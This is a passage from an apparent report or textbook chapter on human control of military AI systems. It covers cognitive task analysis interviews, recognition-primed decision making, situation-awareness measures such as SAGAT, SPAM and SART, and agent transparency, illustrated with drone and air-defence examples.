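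Operators can correct some of this by working through the planned mission in a simulator, where missing steps soon become obvious. Step 3.4 will remain difficult because the hierarchy lists the operator's choices (a manual attack, an autonomous attack, waiting or turning back) but not how a good operator weighs the dust against the failing signal. To find that out, analysts need interviews that uncover expert judgement.

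## Cognitive task analysis: finding out how experts judge

Researchers use a family of methods called cognitive task analysis, mostly interviews, to learn which cues a skilled person notices, what they expect to happen next and which options never occur to them. A list of steps like the drone operator's leaves these out. This information matters for human control because designers can remove a cue without knowing that anyone relied on it. If they replaced the drone's video with a map symbol for each vehicle, the operator could no longer see how thick the dust was.

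In *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit*, Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues (2020) trace the wider field back to disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the downing of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes. Their guide, written for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explains how to carry out most of the interviews below.

### Going through one incident four times

Suppose an air-defence officer on a warship remembers an aircraft that left its civil air route, ignored radio calls and flew towards the ship at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. It was 80 miles away when it turned, and the officer had orders to decide what to do before it came within 40, which left five minutes. The ship's software labelled the aircraft "probable hostile", but the officer held fire. The aircraft was a cargo plane flying around a thunderstorm.

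An analyst could study this decision with the critical decision method, an interview of 90 minutes to two hours or more in which the officer goes through the same incident four times. On the first pass, they choose an unusual incident in which the officer personally made the important decisions. The analyst might ask, "Can you tell me about a time when you weren't sure what an aircraft was?" and then let the officer tell the whole story.

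On the second pass, they build a timeline and mark each point where the officer made a decision or came to understand the situation differently. Useful questions are "When did you first doubt the label?" and "Had you already called the aircraft by then?" Dominguez and colleagues recommend a break at this point so the analyst can tidy the timeline and decide what to ask next.

The third pass takes up most of the detail. At each decision point, the analyst might ask:

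- What did you notice that made you think of the storm?
- If the aircraft was avoiding the storm, what did you expect it to do next?
- What would have convinced you that you were wrong?
- What did you want to know that you couldn't see on the screen?
- What else did you think of doing, and why did you drop it?

The officer might answer that two airliners had made the same turn ten minutes earlier, and that a pilot avoiding the storm would turn back at its northern edge. If the aircraft had flown straight past that edge, the officer would have changed their mind. A screen that showed only the aircraft's current position and a label would support none of this reasoning.

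On the fourth pass, the analyst changes the facts. Asked "What if the sky had been clear?", the officer might say they would have sent a patrolling fighter to take a look, an option the software does not offer. "What if the software had labelled it friendly?" is worth asking about any AI system. If the officer replies that they wouldn't have looked at the weather at all, the answer shows that the label decides whether they check.

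All these questions concern one real event. Hoffman, Crandall and colleagues (2008) report in *Protocols for CTA* that such questions have repeatedly worked better than asking experts to describe how they typically reason.

### Shorter interviews for people who are not specialists

The critical decision method takes time and a skilled interviewer. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, set out to give the US Navy's course designers a method they could learn quickly. Applied cognitive task analysis consists of three interviews, and the analyst combines the results in a table of difficult judgements, common errors and useful cues.

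The first interview produces a task diagram. The expert divides the job into three to six steps and marks the ones that require judgement or problem-solving, so that the analyst knows where to spend the remaining time.

In the second, the knowledge audit, the interviewer goes through aspects of expertise such as noticing faint cues, spotting anomalies and predicting what will happen. For each one, the expert gives an example from experience, explains why beginners find it hard and names the cues. A fire commander told Militello and colleagues that partners searching a burning building should both stop, hold their breath and listen. Beginners sometimes mistake their own breathing for a victim's. The interviewer also asks about equipment that can mislead people, because novices usually trust it. Military analysts could ask almost the same question of anyone who works with AI.

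The third is a simulation interview. The expert works through a challenging scenario and lists the main decisions. For each one, they explain what they think is happening, what they would do, which cues they used, what alternatives they see and what a beginner would get wrong. Militello and colleagues were surprised to find that realism mattered little, and a paper exercise with a map can be enough. Giving several experts the same scenario also shows where they disagree.

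Graduate students with little or no interviewing experience tried out the three interviews on firefighters and naval electronic warfare technicians. They consistently obtained information about expert judgement and turned it into accurate training materials. The evaluation covered the materials but not whether anyone performed better after using them. Militello and colleagues left display design to future work.

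Dominguez and colleagues include a version for systems that do not exist yet, the human-machine teaming knowledge audit. The interviewer describes the planned system, then asks what the user would need to see, predict and redirect. In *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jessica Johnson (2025) describes how Fitzgerald and Morris combined this audit with system logs to study autonomous satellite monitoring. Some operators relied too heavily on the automatic scheduler until they learned its limitations. The logs are valuable because people who rely too much on software may not realise it, and so cannot report it in an interview.

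### From goals to information needs

Goal-directed task analysis starts from what a person is trying to achieve. In their chapter on the method in *Protocols for CTA*, Jones and Endsley break an overall goal into subgoals, list the decisions each subgoal requires, and list the information each decision requires. They sort this information by the three levels of situation awareness (perception, understanding and projection).

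In one example, an Army intelligence officer has to work out whether reconnaissance assets can collect the information the commander needs. The decision is "Can I safely deploy my assets?" To make it, the officer needs to know the terrain, weather and radio range, use these and other facts to work out where the assets could move unseen, and predict what the enemy will do. A display that supports this decision would therefore show cover, weather, radio range and likely enemy movements on one map instead of four screens.

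Jones and Endsley advise against yes-or-no questions because these seldom require anyone to combine information. Their own example is a yes-or-no question. Rewording it as "Where and when would my assets be safest?" would follow their advice and also prompt the analyst to look for information about alternatives.

The analyst records what the officer would ideally know, even if no current sensor can provide it, and ignores how the officer gets the information today. This makes the analysis useful for new AI systems, whose designers would otherwise tend to copy the old screens. Testers can also turn these information needs into questions for measuring situation awareness. The analysis often takes three to ten interview sessions. Jones and Endsley acknowledge that the result depends a good deal on the analyst's and experts' judgement.

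For the officer with the unidentified aircraft, the methods might lead to the following requirements:

| Method | One line of output | What the display has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision method | Two airliners made the same turn ten minutes earlier | Keep recent tracks visible and draw the storm on the same map |
| Task diagram | "Identify the aircraft" is the hardest of five steps | Give evidence of identity more space than the list of weapons |
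| Knowledge audit | The software sometimes swaps labels when two aircraft cross, and beginners miss it | Flag every label that dates from before a crossing |
| Simulation interview | Beginners treat silence as hostile without checking which frequency the ship used | Show which frequencies the ship has tried and whether a civilian crew would hear them |
| Goal-directed task analysis | To decide how the aircraft's course affects the ship, the officer needs its likely path and the time until it reaches 40 miles | Draw the likely path and count down to the limit |

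### Recognition instead of comparison

These interviews changed researchers' view of how experienced people decide. In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues interviewed fire commanders about more than 30 difficult incidents and examined 156 decision points. The commanders had made over 80% of their decisions in less than a minute. They said they had not compared any options, though the researchers had expected them to compare at least two.

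Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, explains this with the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced person recognises a situation as a familiar kind, and so knows which cues matter, which goals are sensible, what to expect next and what response is typical. If the situation is unclear or an expectation fails, they try to build a story that explains the facts. Before acting, they imagine carrying out the response. If it seems to work, they do it; if they see a flaw, they try to fix it, and they consider another response only if they can't. They look for the first option that works, which may not be the best.

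The best-known military evidence comes from *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993), which used the critical decision method to interview 31 experienced people from US Navy cruisers with the Aegis air-defence system. The interviews yielded 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions, of which 103 were judgements about what was happening. The crews made all 103 either by matching features of the situation to ones they knew (about 87%) or by building a story (about 12%).

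Recognition also produced 95% of the options for action, and the crews compared several options in only 5% of their decisions about what to do. If the other 80 decisions were all about what to do, the crews compared options in about four of them. Kaempf, Klein and two colleagues published a fuller account in 1996, and Klein puts the share of comparisons in that account at under 5% too.

The figures describe what the crews remembered doing and do not measure how often they were right. Klein treats experts' strategies as the standard for tasks like these because the tasks have no agreed correct answer, so a bad habit shared by the experts would be hard to detect.

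### What this means for ranked recommendations

Many decision support systems present a ranked list of options, which suits a person who compares them. Suppose the ship's software suggests, in order, a second radio warning, an interception by a fighter and a missile. An officer who has recognised that the aircraft is detouring around a storm already plans to wait for it to turn back. That plan is not on the list, and reading the list uses up some of the five minutes.

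An officer who has not recognised the situation may start with the first item, imagine it working and not consider the others. If Klein's model is right, the second and third items have little influence in such cases, and the officer has less choice than the screen appears to offer. The quality of the first recommendation would then matter far more than the quality of the list as a whole.

Software could do more for the officer by helping with the 56% of decisions that concern what is going on. It could show which features fit the label "hostile" and which do not, and what to expect the aircraft to do next if it is avoiding the storm. It could also help the officer think through a plan by showing how many seconds they can wait before interception becomes impossible.

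Ranked lists may still help, because people who do not compare options might decide better if they did, and a list could include a good option that nobody had recognised. Klein answers that people who have to use an unnatural strategy become confused or reject the support. That is more convincing for an officer with five minutes to decide than for a targeting team with two days. Across the studies Klein summarises, from tank platoon leaders to design engineers, recognition accounted for 50% to 95% of decision points, so in some jobs up to half the decisions may work differently.

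### When experts mean different things by control

Designers can turn an interview into a requirement only if they understand the expert's words as the expert meant them. In a study published in 2025, Dutch and Australian researchers tested how far specialists in human control share a vocabulary. In 2024 they interviewed twelve experts: four from human factors, four from engineering and AI, three from philosophy and one from the military.

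One study used the repertory grid technique, which dates from 1955. The interviewer presents three examples and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. The eight examples in this study included a car, a Reaper drone, an anti-radar munition and an AI agent that spreads false stories on social media. An expert might pair the car with the Reaper because a person steers both continuously, whereas people set the munition's limits before launch. The expert then rates all eight systems from 1 to 5 on that distinction. Experts can show which distinctions they use without having to define "control" first.

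The twelve experts produced 156 distinctions. The researchers sorted 111 of them into 17 common groups, the most frequent being autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control and whether the system has a physical body. No distinction came up in all twelve interviews. To measure the overlap between two experts, the researchers divided the number of distinctions they shared by the number that either of them used:

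$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average score over all pairs of experts was 0.1755. Two experts with ten distinctions each would score about that if they shared three (3/17 ≈ 0.176). Even when the experts used similar terms, they often applied them differently. Their ratings varied most for team membership, trust, moral sensitivity and training.

The researchers grouped the labels by hand, and the overlap depends partly on how they did so. With only one military expert in the sample, the study provides little evidence about how operators think. Still, the result is a reason for caution when writing "the operator shall have appropriate trust in the system" into a specification, because the engineer and the human factors specialist may both agree to the sentence and then build and test different things.

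### Memory, small samples and unspoken knowledge

The officer in the example now knows that the aircraft was a cargo plane, so they may remember the storm as the decisive clue even if they hardly thought about it at the time. Dominguez and colleagues point out that experts often remember unusual cases in detail, but a detailed memory can still be wrong. Analysts can check the timeline against radar recordings and voice logs, much as the Norwegian researchers did with their drone trainees. Simulation interviews avoid part of the problem because the expert does not know how the scenario ends.

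Logs do not help analysts choose which incidents to study. The critical decision method relies on events that people remember because they were difficult. An operator who approves 120 recommendations an hour probably does not remember the ones that should have worried them, because nothing seemed wrong. To study those, an analyst would have to put faulty recommendations into an ordinary-looking simulated shift and ask the operator about them afterwards.

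Samples are small because experts are scarce and the analysis is slow. *Protocols for CTA* puts transcription alone at seven to ten hours for every hour of recorded thinking aloud, so four two-hour sessions would take 56 to 80 hours to type up. Dominguez and colleagues recommend at least three or four experts for a knowledge audit. If only one expert in four knows a certain cue, the chance of missing it is 32% with four interviews and 6% with ten.

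Defenders of the method can reply that one officer is enough to reveal a cue, and that later experiments can establish how much the cue helps. This is a good answer when the aim is to design a display, but a weaker one for percentages such as those from the Navy study. The study's 183 decisions came from only 14 incidents, so a few unusual incidents could have shifted the results considerably.

The more basic objection is that experts cannot put much of what they know into words. Some of the Navy instructors whom Militello and colleagues consulted thought people learn judgement on board ship, and writing it down would only produce another list of procedures. Johnson writes that experts who teach without cognitive task analysis leave out up to 40–70% of the key steps or cues, but gives no source for the figure.

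Experts can often describe what they saw even when they can't explain how they judged it, so it helps to ask about particular events, beginners' mistakes and differences between examples. Designers can also test an expert's account. If officers say they rely on earlier aircraft tracks, designers can run a trial with the tracks removed from the display and measure whether identification gets worse. If it doesn't, the officers were probably using something else.

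### When AI conducts the interviews

AI could make these methods cheaper. Johnson reviewed 15 studies of automation in cognitive task analysis and concluded that AI works best as an assistant to a human interviewer, for example by pointing out a topic the interviewer missed. In the studies of fully automated interviews, automation lowered the quality of the knowledge obtained by an average of about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.3).

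The most informative comparison in the review is van den Bent and colleagues' 2025 study of transport tasks. AI-led interviews took 10 minutes instead of 35, but the models of the experts' knowledge they produced lacked roughly 20–30% of the concepts that human interviewers had found. Between 19% and 32% of the content was never mentioned by the expert. The missing concepts might be acceptable in a quick first round, but the invented material is more dangerous because a made-up cue could end up in a display requirement and be attributed to an expert.

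Johnson's averages should be read with caution. The reference list omits several of the studies behind them. The studies of ordinary interviews compared them with no interviews at all, while the studies of full automation compared it with human interviewers, so the effect sizes for different levels of automation are not directly comparable. Newer models may also make fewer of these mistakes. Johnson's advice to take every rule the AI has extracted back to the expert and ask whether it is correct still holds.

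### When the expertise fades

All these methods need people who have made the judgements themselves. Once software identifies the aircraft and people mostly confirm its labels, fewer officers will have difficult incidents to describe. If a third of a ship's air-defence team leaves each year, only about 30% of those who learned the job without the software will remain after three years.

The people who stay may also lose their skill. Johnson cites a 2024 paper by Macnamara and colleagues, who warn that AI assistance may make experts lose their skills faster and hinder beginners' learning, without either group noticing. Good results can hide the loss while the software works. For example, an officer who has stopped looking at the weather will make the same decisions as before until the software gets a storm wrong.

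Armed forces can interview their experts before they introduce a system. The interviews preserve a description of the skill but not the skill itself. Johnson recommends regular practice without AI, and asking experts to criticise the software's output instead of only approving it. An officer who is asked what the AI got wrong has to form their own judgement. Both measures take time that the software was supposed to save, so commanders will be tempted to drop them when a unit is busy.

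A new kind of expertise may replace some of what is lost. Officers who work with the software for years could learn that it swaps labels when aircraft cross, or that it becomes unreliable near storms. The equipment question in the knowledge audit is a good way to collect such lessons. But to recognise that a label is wrong, an officer must still be able to identify the aircraft without it. A major software update may also make some of the lessons obsolete, and at first nobody will have had more than a few weeks to learn the new version's faults.

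## Measuring situation awareness and understanding of the AI

Interviews with experts show what an operator needs to notice. Testers then have to find out whether the operator notices it during a mission and knows what the AI is doing.

### Three levels of awareness, and what AI adds

Suppose an operator supervises three drones watching a supply road. A friendly convoy is due to reach a bridge on the road at 14:20. Two trucks have parked beside the bridge, and the software has labelled them "civilian". Drone 2, the only one that can see them, has to fly home for fuel at 14:10.

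Endsley's 1995 model divides situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. For example, an operator perceives two trucks and a drone's fuel level. They comprehend that the trucks are where an ambush party might wait, and that only one drone is watching them. If they also project, they realise that nobody will be watching the trucks when a convoy arrives. An operator can see every fact on the screen and still miss this, because the map doesn't show a gap in coverage that will open in a few minutes.

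The operator also has to be aware of the software itself. Suppose heavy rain began at 13:54, the camera lost its clear view, and the software kept the last label it had given the trucks. Knowing at 14:06 that the label is twelve minutes old is awareness of the system's present state. Knowing that the software always keeps its last label when it loses sight of a vehicle is part of the operator's mental model, which they bring to every mission. Knowing that the labels are unreliable in heavy rain is boundary awareness, or knowledge of where the system stops working. An experienced operator may have an excellent mental model and still not notice that it has started to rain.

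Boundaries are hard to see from the operator's chair. Many image classifiers have a fixed set of categories and always return a best guess, even for an object that fits none of them. The software calculates a raw score *z* for each category and converts the scores into percentages:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the categories are truck, tank and bus. A clear image of a truck scores 6 for truck, 1 for tank and 2 for bus, which converts to 97.6% for truck. A combine harvester, which was not in the training data, scores 0 for truck, −4 for tank and −5 for bus. All three scores are poor, but they also convert to 97.6% for truck because the percentages depend only on the differences between the scores. The map therefore shows both vehicles as near-certain trucks.

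If asked, this operator would probably say they had understood the situation, because nothing on the screen gave them a reason to doubt it. Testers therefore cannot rely on self-report alone to show that an operator understands an AI system, and must also compare what the operator believes with what is true.

### Freezing the simulation: SAGAT

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised, makes this comparison in a simulator. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, drew on 14 earlier reviews to recommend how to use it. For the drone operator, a test might go like this:

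1. The tester writes questions from the operator's goals, usually with the help of a goal-directed task analysis. Each needs a clear right answer. "Is the convoy safe?" is a matter of opinion, whereas "Which drone will be watching the bridge at 14:20?" is not.
2. The operator does three to five practice runs, so that the freezes do not come as a surprise.
3. The tester freezes the simulation at random moments, at least two or three times per scenario. The first freeze comes no earlier than three minutes in, and the others follow at intervals of three to six minutes.
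4. The screens go blank, so the operator cannot look anything up.
5. The operator answers 10 to 15 questions covering all three levels, in two minutes or less. Then the simulation resumes.
6. The tester scores the answers against the simulator's record and the judgement of experts who know everything that was happening. Each level gets its own score.

Testers also need a ground truth for questions about the AI. They can check the software's log to find how old the label was at the freeze. If a question asks what the software will do next, they can let it run and compare the answer with what it does.

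Armed forces have adapted the method to larger exercises, with some loss of rigour. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a training exercise in which a questionnaire appeared on each staff member's monitor at two set times a day. Anyone who worked out the schedule could have studied the map just beforehand, which is why Moens and colleagues recommend random timing.

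### Questions during the task, and self-rating

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the screens on. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts the question when they have a moment, and answers it. The tester records whether the answer is right and how long it took. If one operator takes 15 seconds to find out when Drone 2 must leave and another takes two, the faster operator understands the situation better or at least knows where to find the information.

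Under SPAM, operators therefore get credit for using the display well, which seems fair, since nobody needs to memorise the fuel levels of three drones if they can read them at a glance. Testers can also work the questions into the scenario. For example, a tester playing the convoy commander might ask over the radio, "Who'll be watching the bridge when I get there?"

With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate themselves after the mission. In the short version they give a score from 1 to 7 for the demands on their attention (*D*), the attention they were able to supply (*S*) and their understanding of the situation (*U*). The tester then calculates

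$$SA = U - (D - S)$$

The score ranges from −5 to 13. No term in this formula depends on what was actually happening, so an operator who concentrated hard on the wrong truck would get a good score. Two of the three terms are closer to measures of workload than of knowledge.

### A confident operator who cannot project

Suppose the tester freezes the drone operator's simulation at 14:06 and asks twelve multiple-choice questions, four at each level. Here are six of them:

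| Level | Question | Operator's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many vehicles have parked beside the bridge? | Two | Two |
| Perception | How old is the image behind their label? | Under a minute | 12 minutes |
| Comprehension | Which vehicles are the greatest danger to the convoy? | The parked trucks | The parked trucks |
| Comprehension | How many drones would we have to lose before nobody could see them? | One | One |
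| Projection | Which drone will be watching the bridge when the convoy arrives? | Drone 2 | None |
| Projection | What will the map show for the trucks after Drone 2 leaves? | No label | "Civilian", as before |

Over three freezes, the operator correctly answers 10 of the 12 perception questions, 8 of the 12 comprehension questions and 3 of the 12 projection questions. Each question has four options, so guessing would also get 3 of 12 right on average. Yet after the mission the operator rates their understanding at 6, the demands at 3 and their attention at 6, which gives a SART score of 6 − (3 − 6) = 9, near the top of the scale.

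The separate SAGAT scores indicate that the operator reads the screen well but does not work out what will happen next. A display that shows when each drone will leave, and what will then go unwatched, might therefore help more than another week of training. From the combined score alone, 21 out of 36 (58%), a reader might conclude that the operator was mediocre and needed more practice in general.

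With only twelve questions, though, an operator with an even chance of getting each one right would still score three or fewer about 7% of the time. So the tester should see the same pattern in several operators before redesigning the screen.

### How well the measures work

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) gives the most detailed comparison. It counts how often each method detected a difference in awareness that researchers had predicted, for example between two displays. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, with freezes, separate analysis by level or question, and enough participants. SPAM's rate was 64%.

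SPAM was also more disruptive than SAGAT. It harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found such an effect. SAGAT stops the mission to ask questions, so operators don't have to answer them while flying drones. SPAM scores also correlate with workload, and operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so SPAM may miss the moments when awareness is worst.

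These percentages show how well the methods work only if the researchers' predictions were correct. If researchers expected a new display to improve awareness and it did not, an accurate method would find no difference and be counted as a failure, which lowers its percentage. Selective publication probably raises the percentages, because journals prefer studies that find a difference. Moens and colleagues note that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, although those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

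Endsley found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which partly answers the objection that blank screens turn SAGAT into a memory test. A harder problem is that the questions may change what operators pay attention to. For example, operators who have been asked how old a label is may start checking. Moens and colleagues regard this problem as unresolved. Testers can limit this effect by varying the questions and checking whether scores on a topic jump after it first appears.

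There is little evidence on the reliability of these measures. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT scores (Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 is a common minimum) ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Low values do not necessarily indicate a flaw in the measure, because an operator can know a lot about fuel and little about trucks. The reviews contain no reliability evidence for SPAM or SART.

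SART's main problem is that most studies found no significant correlation between its scores and those from SAGAT or SPAM. Endsley attributes this to people rating their confidence and workload rather than their awareness. The outcome also affects their ratings. If the convoy gets through because the trucks really were civilian, the operator is likely to remember understanding the situation better than they did. One study used a method that records the accuracy of each answer and the person's confidence in it, and found that SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy.

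Confidence is still worth measuring alongside accuracy. An operator who is wrong about which drone will cover the bridge will look again if unsure, but not if confident. Self-ratings can reveal operators who are confident but wrong, provided the tester also has the right answers.

Other measures don't use questions. Trained observers can rate an operator's behaviour, and in one study of 14 people in an infantry setting, these ratings agreed with SAGAT scores. Eye trackers record where people look, but only 4 of 10 studies found a significant link between eye movements and SAGAT scores. An eye tracker can show that the operator looked at Drone 2's fuel level, but not whether they connected it with the convoy.

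Testers need some of these alternatives because they cannot freeze a live mission. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) reports that "situational awareness" is a common requirement for systems under test, but operational testers have no single standard way to measure it. A contractor could therefore meet the requirement with a favourable questionnaire. The paper also predicts that measurement will become harder, and more important, as AI spreads.

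### Testing mental models and boundary awareness

A tester learns little about boundary awareness from a simulated mission in which the software works well throughout, because the operator can answer every question about the trucks and the drones without thinking about where the labels fail. To test boundary awareness, the tester has to use a scenario that crosses a boundary or ask about cases outside the scenario.

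A simple test is to show an operator 20 new scenes, ask whether the software will label each one correctly, and then run the software on them. Suppose it labels 12 correctly. An operator who expects it to succeed every time makes 12 correct predictions (60%) but foresees none of the 8 failures. Another operator foresees 5 of the failures but wrongly expects failure in 3 other scenes, making 14 correct predictions (70%). The overall scores are fairly close, but only the second operator would know when to check the video themselves. The tester should therefore report prediction accuracy separately for the software's failures and successes.

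Asking operators to explain their predictions also helps. An operator might predict that the AI will fail because the scene is dark, when the real cause is that tarpaulins hide the vehicles' outlines. The operator would be right about this scene but would wrongly expect the AI to succeed in a sunny one where tarpaulins also cover the vehicles.

Armies already test people's understanding of each other in a similar way. Before an operation, subordinate commanders give a back brief, in which they explain to their commander how they plan to carry out their task. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, explain that the commander can then correct misunderstandings and adjust the plan. An operator could give a back brief about the AI, explaining what it will do if it loses the trucks, what would make its labels wrong, and what the operator will do then. This would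 take a few minutes and require no simulator. But a fluent explanation may only mean that the operator has read the manual, so the tester should still compare the explanation with the software's behaviour.

Large language models make it harder for operators to learn when the AI is likely to fail. An operator can see rain and remember that the camera works poorly in it. A chatbot that summarizes field reports may handle 30 of them well and then drop the word "not" from the next, with no outward sign that this report was difficult. Operators may never be able to predict individual errors of this kind, but they can learn which kinds of statement to check against the original, and a test can measure whether they have learned this.

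### Showing operators the AI's reasons

Designers can try to improve awareness by showing operators the AI's reasoning. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* reports that Chen and colleagues define transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model has three levels that correspond to Endsley's.

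Suppose the drone operator's software recommends at 14:06 that Drone 3 fly to the bridge. At level 1, the display shows the proposed route and the goal of keeping the trucks in view. Level 2 adds the reasoning, which is that Drone 2 must leave at 14:10 and Drone 3 has the most fuel. Level 3 adds projected outcomes and uncertainty. Drone 3 will arrive at 14:16, a village to the north will go unwatched for 20 minutes, and there is a 30% chance that cloud will block the view of the bridge. An operator who knows that the village is on the convoy's alternative route could reject the plan at level 3, but would have no reason to if the display stopped at level 2.

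*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 of the classic experiments, which date from before 2025. Nine measured situation awareness, and their results were positive or neutral. In one, people monitored an autonomous squad member, a robot that moves with infantry, as it crossed an urban area. Information about hazards, constraints and uncertainties improved their comprehension and projection. In another, participants planned missions for a crewed helicopter working with uncrewed aircraft. Symbols for the agent's reasoning, projected outcomes and uncertainties improved their situation awareness, measured with SAGAT.

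A third positive result, from nuclear control room operators, relied on SART. Since SART seems to measure confidence, the explanations may have made these operators more confident without making them better informed.

Researchers have also run many experiments in which people plan missions for several uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. More transparency generally helped participants accept good advice and reject bad advice more accurately, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment of this kind, found that information about the automation's confidence did not bring the same improvement. This may be because operators can check a stated reason, such as Drone 3's fuel level, but "80% confident" doesn't show them which part of the plan is doubtful.

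Explanations can also make operators' decisions worse. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some studies found no benefit from transparency and that in one case it made people less accurate, because they became more inclined to agree with the automation. Since a good explanation can persuade operators to accept a bad plan, transparency tests should include bad advice with plausible reasons and measure whether operators recognize that the advice is bad.

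A language model's explanation of a recommendation may not match the process that led to it, because the explanation is itself generated text. An agent that follows rules its designers wrote avoids this problem, since the display can show the rule it actually applied. An operator who carefully reads a language model's explanation could form a clear but mistaken idea of the system, and score badly on prediction questions despite feeling well informed.

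Tests of operators working with such models are at an early stage. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline assistant for Brazilian Air Force image analysts. It uses a manual on identifying radars and other electronic equipment to answer questions, and cites the passages it used. Citations avoid part of the explanation problem, because the analyst can read the passage and judge whether it supports the answer.

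In a pilot, four analysts and the assistant took the same ten-question test on the manual. The assistant matched the analysts' score of 8 out of 10 and finished in 7.1 minutes, while the analysts averaged 26.5. The analysts worked without the assistant, so the pilot provides a baseline but doesn't show how aware they would be of its mistakes. Dantas and colleagues plan to compare working with and without the assistant.

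The equal scores do not show whether analysts can correct the assistant's mistakes. If an analyst and the assistant get the same two questions wrong, the analyst cannot correct those answers, and together they will still score 8. If they get different questions wrong, an analyst who knows when to doubt the assistant could score 10, while one who always defers to it would score 8. A useful follow-up would ask analysts, before they see the right answers, which of the assistant's answers they think are wrong.

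### A label or a cause

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is more than a name. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) argues that human factors is prone to "folk models", which replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. No evidence could refute these models, and researchers apply them to situations they were never meant to explain. The paper's main example was complacency about automation, but critics make the same charge against situation awareness.

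If the convoy in the bridge example drives into an ambush, an investigator might conclude that the operator lost situation awareness. The investigator's evidence is that the operator let the convoy proceed with nobody watching the trucks. According to the objection, the supposed cause only redescribes the event, so it doesn't help anyone prevent the next one.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, workload and trust are viable concepts that help to explain and predict how people and systems perform together. They denied that these concepts are unfalsifiable. SAGAT supports them on this point, because the tester freezes the mission and measures the operator's awareness before anyone knows the outcome. If good scores failed to match success, and bad scores failure, as often as they matched, that would be evidence against the theory.

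Researchers disagree about how strongly measures of situation awareness correlate with performance. Endsley reported average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. But Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that these averages included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so, which left out about half of the 241 effects they found in 38 of the same papers. When they included every reported effect, the average correlation was 0.29, and they calculated that the filtering had inflated the average by 56%.

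Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predicting performance if it contained at least one significant positive correlation. Bakdash and colleagues showed how easy this is. In a typical paper with 24 participants, a true correlation of 0.29 has a 41% chance of reaching significance. The median paper reported three correlations, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is

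$$1 - (1 - 0.41)^3 \approx 0.79$$

Most such papers would therefore get full marks, even though any single test would usually miss the effect. If there were no true correlation, about 14% of papers with three tests would still get full marks by chance.

A larger analysis by Bakdash (2021), covering 678 effects from 77 papers, put the average correlation between situation awareness and performance at 0.26, with individual effects plausibly ranging from −0.15 to 0.60. At the average, awareness accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, calls the relationship moderately positive. These analyses could have found no relationship, so their results count against the charge that the concept is unfalsifiable. But designers cannot assume that improving awareness will improve performance much.

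Situation awareness matters for human control mainly in the few cases where the AI system is wrong, so a weak correlation with average performance is less worrying than it sounds. Suppose 95 of a system's 100 strike recommendations are sound. An operator who understands nothing and approves them all makes 95 correct decisions. An operator who catches four of the five bad ones but wrongly rejects three good ones makes 96. The two perform almost equally, but only the second could have prevented most of the bad strikes.

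Dekker and Hollnagel's advice to break large ideas into measurable parts remains useful. For example, if designers learn that nine out of twelve operators did not know that a label was old, they know what to fix. They would learn very little from being told that the operators had poor awareness. The specific finding would be useful even if the term "situation awareness" did not exist.

### Awareness spread across a team and its tools

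The methods described so far measure situation awareness in individuals. A rival theory, distributed situation awareness, treats it as a property of the whole sociotechnical system. *Broken components versus broken systems*, written in response to Dekker, goes further, arguing that systems, not people, lose situation awareness.

In the bridge example, Drone 2's software stores the time when the drone must leave, the convoy commander knows when the convoy will arrive, and the operator knows about the trucks. By 14:06, all the facts needed to see the danger are available, but nobody has put them together. Blaming the operator for poor projection would be partly unfair if the convoy's arrival time never appeared on their screen. Moens and colleagues cite Dekker's warning about investigators who look back at an accident and accuse people of "losing" situation awareness.

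Analysts can study distributed awareness by drawing a propositional network. The analyst writes down each piece of knowledge and links related pieces. For example, "Drone 2 leaves at 14:10" and "the convoy reaches the bridge at 14:20" would both connect to "somebody must watch the trucks". The analyst then marks which person or machine holds each piece and where it must be sent. In this example, the analyst could use the network to propose software that compares the two times and gives a warning, so the fix would not depend on a more alert operator.

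Researchers have tried such networks in civilian and military case studies, but Moens and colleagues found few tools for measuring awareness across a whole system. Salmon had earlier reviewed the available methods for military command and control in *Situation awareness measurement*, after friendly-fire deaths in the 2003 Iraq war, and concluded that no valid and reliable technique yet existed for that setting.

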